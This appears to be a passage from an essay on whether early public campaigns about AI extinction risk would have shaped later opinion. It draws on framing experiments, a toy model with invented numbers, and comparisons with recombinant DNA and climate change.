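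One of them, John Gastil, said in the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies' *Survey Finds Emotional Reactions to Nanotechnology* that as the subject became more prominent, public attitudes might divide as they had over nuclear power or climate change. Nanotechnology never became that prominent. It went into sunscreens and computer chips without becoming a subject that voters argued about, and no party took it up. Its history therefore cannot show that early engagement worked, because there was no developing conflict for engagement to prevent.

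### What framing experiments measure

Historical cases mix the effects of framing with those of money, party leaders and events. An experiment can isolate the effect of framing. Suppose a city is considering limits on new building. Researchers divide participants at random into three groups, so that the groups start out alike on average. One group reads a description of the proposal that emphasizes protecting open space, another reads one that emphasizes the cost to the local economy, and the third reads a neutral one. Everyone then answers the same question about whether they support the limits. The framing effect is the difference between a group's average answer and the neutral group's.

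For a long time, most framing experiments showed each participant only one frame, although people usually hear from both sides in politics. Dennis Chong and James Druckman's *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007) tested competing frames. Adults and students gave opinions on urban growth, as in the example above, or on whether an extremist group should be allowed to hold a rally. The researchers varied which arguments participants read, how often they read them, and whether the arguments were strong or weak, based on how persuasive other people had found them beforehand.

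The strength of an argument mattered more than repetition, and reading a weak argument again did not make it strong. When people read strong arguments from both sides, the two largely cancelled out, and opinion ended up near where it would have been without either. A weak argument set against a strong one could push some people further towards the other side. An advocate who speaks first may therefore gain nothing by it if people find the argument far-fetched. Many people may have found extinction risk far-fetched in 2015, when no machine seemed remotely capable of causing it, although 44% of Monmouth's respondents were already at least somewhat worried.

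The same two researchers tested the effect of timing in *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), the study that bears most directly on the rival claim. In two experiments they gave people competing messages either together or days or weeks apart. One experiment concerned the Patriot Act, the American law that widened police and surveillance powers after the attacks of 2001. A person might first read that the law helped to catch terrorists and later that it threatened civil liberties. Messages that arrived together again cancelled each other out. When they arrived separately, most people gave more weight to the later one, because the effect of the earlier one had faded.

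Some people behaved differently, and the researchers could produce this difference by changing the task participants did while reading. They asked some participants to say how far each statement raised or lowered their support for the law, which encouraged them to form an opinion on the spot and remember it. They asked others to judge the style of the language, so these participants later had to build an opinion from whatever they could recall. Those who had formed an opinion while reading tended to stick to it and gave the earlier message more weight.

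Both kinds of participant had to read what the experimenters gave them, but outside a laboratory people choose what to read. *A Source of Bias in Public Opinion Stability* (Druckman, Fein and Leeper, 2012) reports an experiment on health care policy in which participants chose their own information over time. Druckman and his colleagues write that the results "dramatically deviate" from the earlier findings. The first frame now had the stronger effect, because people who had formed a view looked for material that agreed with it and rejected the later frame, much as participants did when experimenters repeated the early message several times.

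This is the strongest experimental support for the rival claim. However, the effect occurs only if people keep reading about the subject, and few people were looking for articles on AI risk between 2015 and 2022. The advantage also goes to whoever is first, whatever they say, so somebody who first heard of AI through a film, an employer or a useful chatbot would protect that impression against the safety advocates in the same way.

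### An early safety frame and a later rival

A small example shows how much depends on the kind of audience. Let 50 be a person's support for strict AI safety rules, out of 100, before any campaign. In 2015 an advocate persuades them that advanced AI could be catastrophic, which raises support by 10 points. In 2023 an opponent tells them that strict rules would hand the technology to China, which would lower an undecided person's support by 10. Support after the second message is

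$$S = 50 + 10k^{8} - 10(1-d)$$

where $k$ is the share of the early effect that survives each year and $d$ is the share of the later message that the person discounts because they already hold a view.

Someone who forms lasting opinions might keep 95% of the 2015 campaign's effect each year and discount half of the opponent's message. Their support in 2023 is then 50 + 6.6 − 5, or 51.6. Someone who relies on recent information might keep half of the effect each year and discount none of the opponent's message. After eight years, less than 0.05 of a point remains, and their support is 40. Both would have ended at 40 without the campaign, so it raised the first person's support by 11.6 points and the second's by almost nothing.

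All these values are invented, and assuming that half of an effect lasts a year is generous, since effects in the experiments faded within weeks. But the example shows what would have to be true for the rival claim to hold. In Monmouth's 2015 poll, 12% of Americans said they had heard a lot about recent developments in AI. If the campaign had reached only those people and all of them had formed lasting opinions, average support in 2023 would have been 1.4 points higher. If only one in five had, the gain would have been about 0.3 points, too small for most polls to detect.

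An advocate who waits and answers the opponent in 2023 does better with the second person. Two strong messages that arrive together roughly cancel, so support returns to 50, a gain of 10 points. For anyone who relies on recent information, having a good argument and a speaker ready when the opponent appears matters far more than having spoken first. Ras1513 had asked for something close to this on LessWrong.

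### When an early framing lasts

In the experiments, an early framing lasted when people formed a definite opinion on first hearing it and then heard it again or sought it out. The climate framing lasted among voters only until party leaders disagreed and their supporters noticed. The recombinant DNA framing lasted best among the people who had to follow the rules. They were few, had little money at stake and depended on an agency that could act at once. The table compares these two cases with AI in the year of the first open letter and the year the European Commission proposed its AI law.

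| Condition | Recombinant DNA, 1975 | Climate change, 1988 | AI, 2015 | AI, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who would have to change | A small number of laboratories | Most of the economy | A few research groups | Several large developers, and many firms using their models |
| Money at stake | Little | Enormous | Moderate and rising | Large |
| A specific request | Yes, to put off named experiments | Partly, to cut emissions | No, only more research | Yes, in proposals to officials |
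| A body able to act at once | The NIH, through its grants | None | None | The EU, though slowly, and US export officials |
| Party leaders divided | No | Not yet | No | Hardly |
| Public following the issue | Briefly | For a summer, then on and off | Barely | Barely |

In 2015 AI resembled recombinant DNA in some important ways. There were few serious laboratories, the political parties had no position, and the leading researchers were willing to sign a letter together. An agreement among them would have met less commercial resistance than at any later time. But Google already owned DeepMind, no public agency paid for most of the work, and nobody could name an experiment that ought to wait. Berg's letter had asked biologists to stop particular experiments, whereas the 2015 AI letter asked for research that its signatories mostly wanted to do anyway, so it contained nothing that an agency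 could enforce or a later opponent could overturn.

By 2021 there were specific proposals and officials who could use them. The money at stake had also grown, with Microsoft investing $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. The public was still not following the subject, so a campaign that year would have had to get people interested as well as shape their views, using GPT-3 as its main example. Some people would have formed lasting opinions, but most would probably have forgotten the message by the time they tried ChatGPT. Both groups would still have listened to their own party's leaders afterwards.

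The partisan danger looks a little different for AI than it did for climate change. In 1990 voters in both parties worried about the environment, and Republican leaders later gave their supporters reasons to stop. In 2026 most Republicans wanted more regulation of AI even though a Republican president was telling them it would hold the country back. Their concern has so far persisted despite the kind of messages from party leaders that eroded agreement on climate. But they have heard such messages about AI for only a few years, and Republican voters' views on global warming still matched Democrats' four years after Republican leaders turned against the science.
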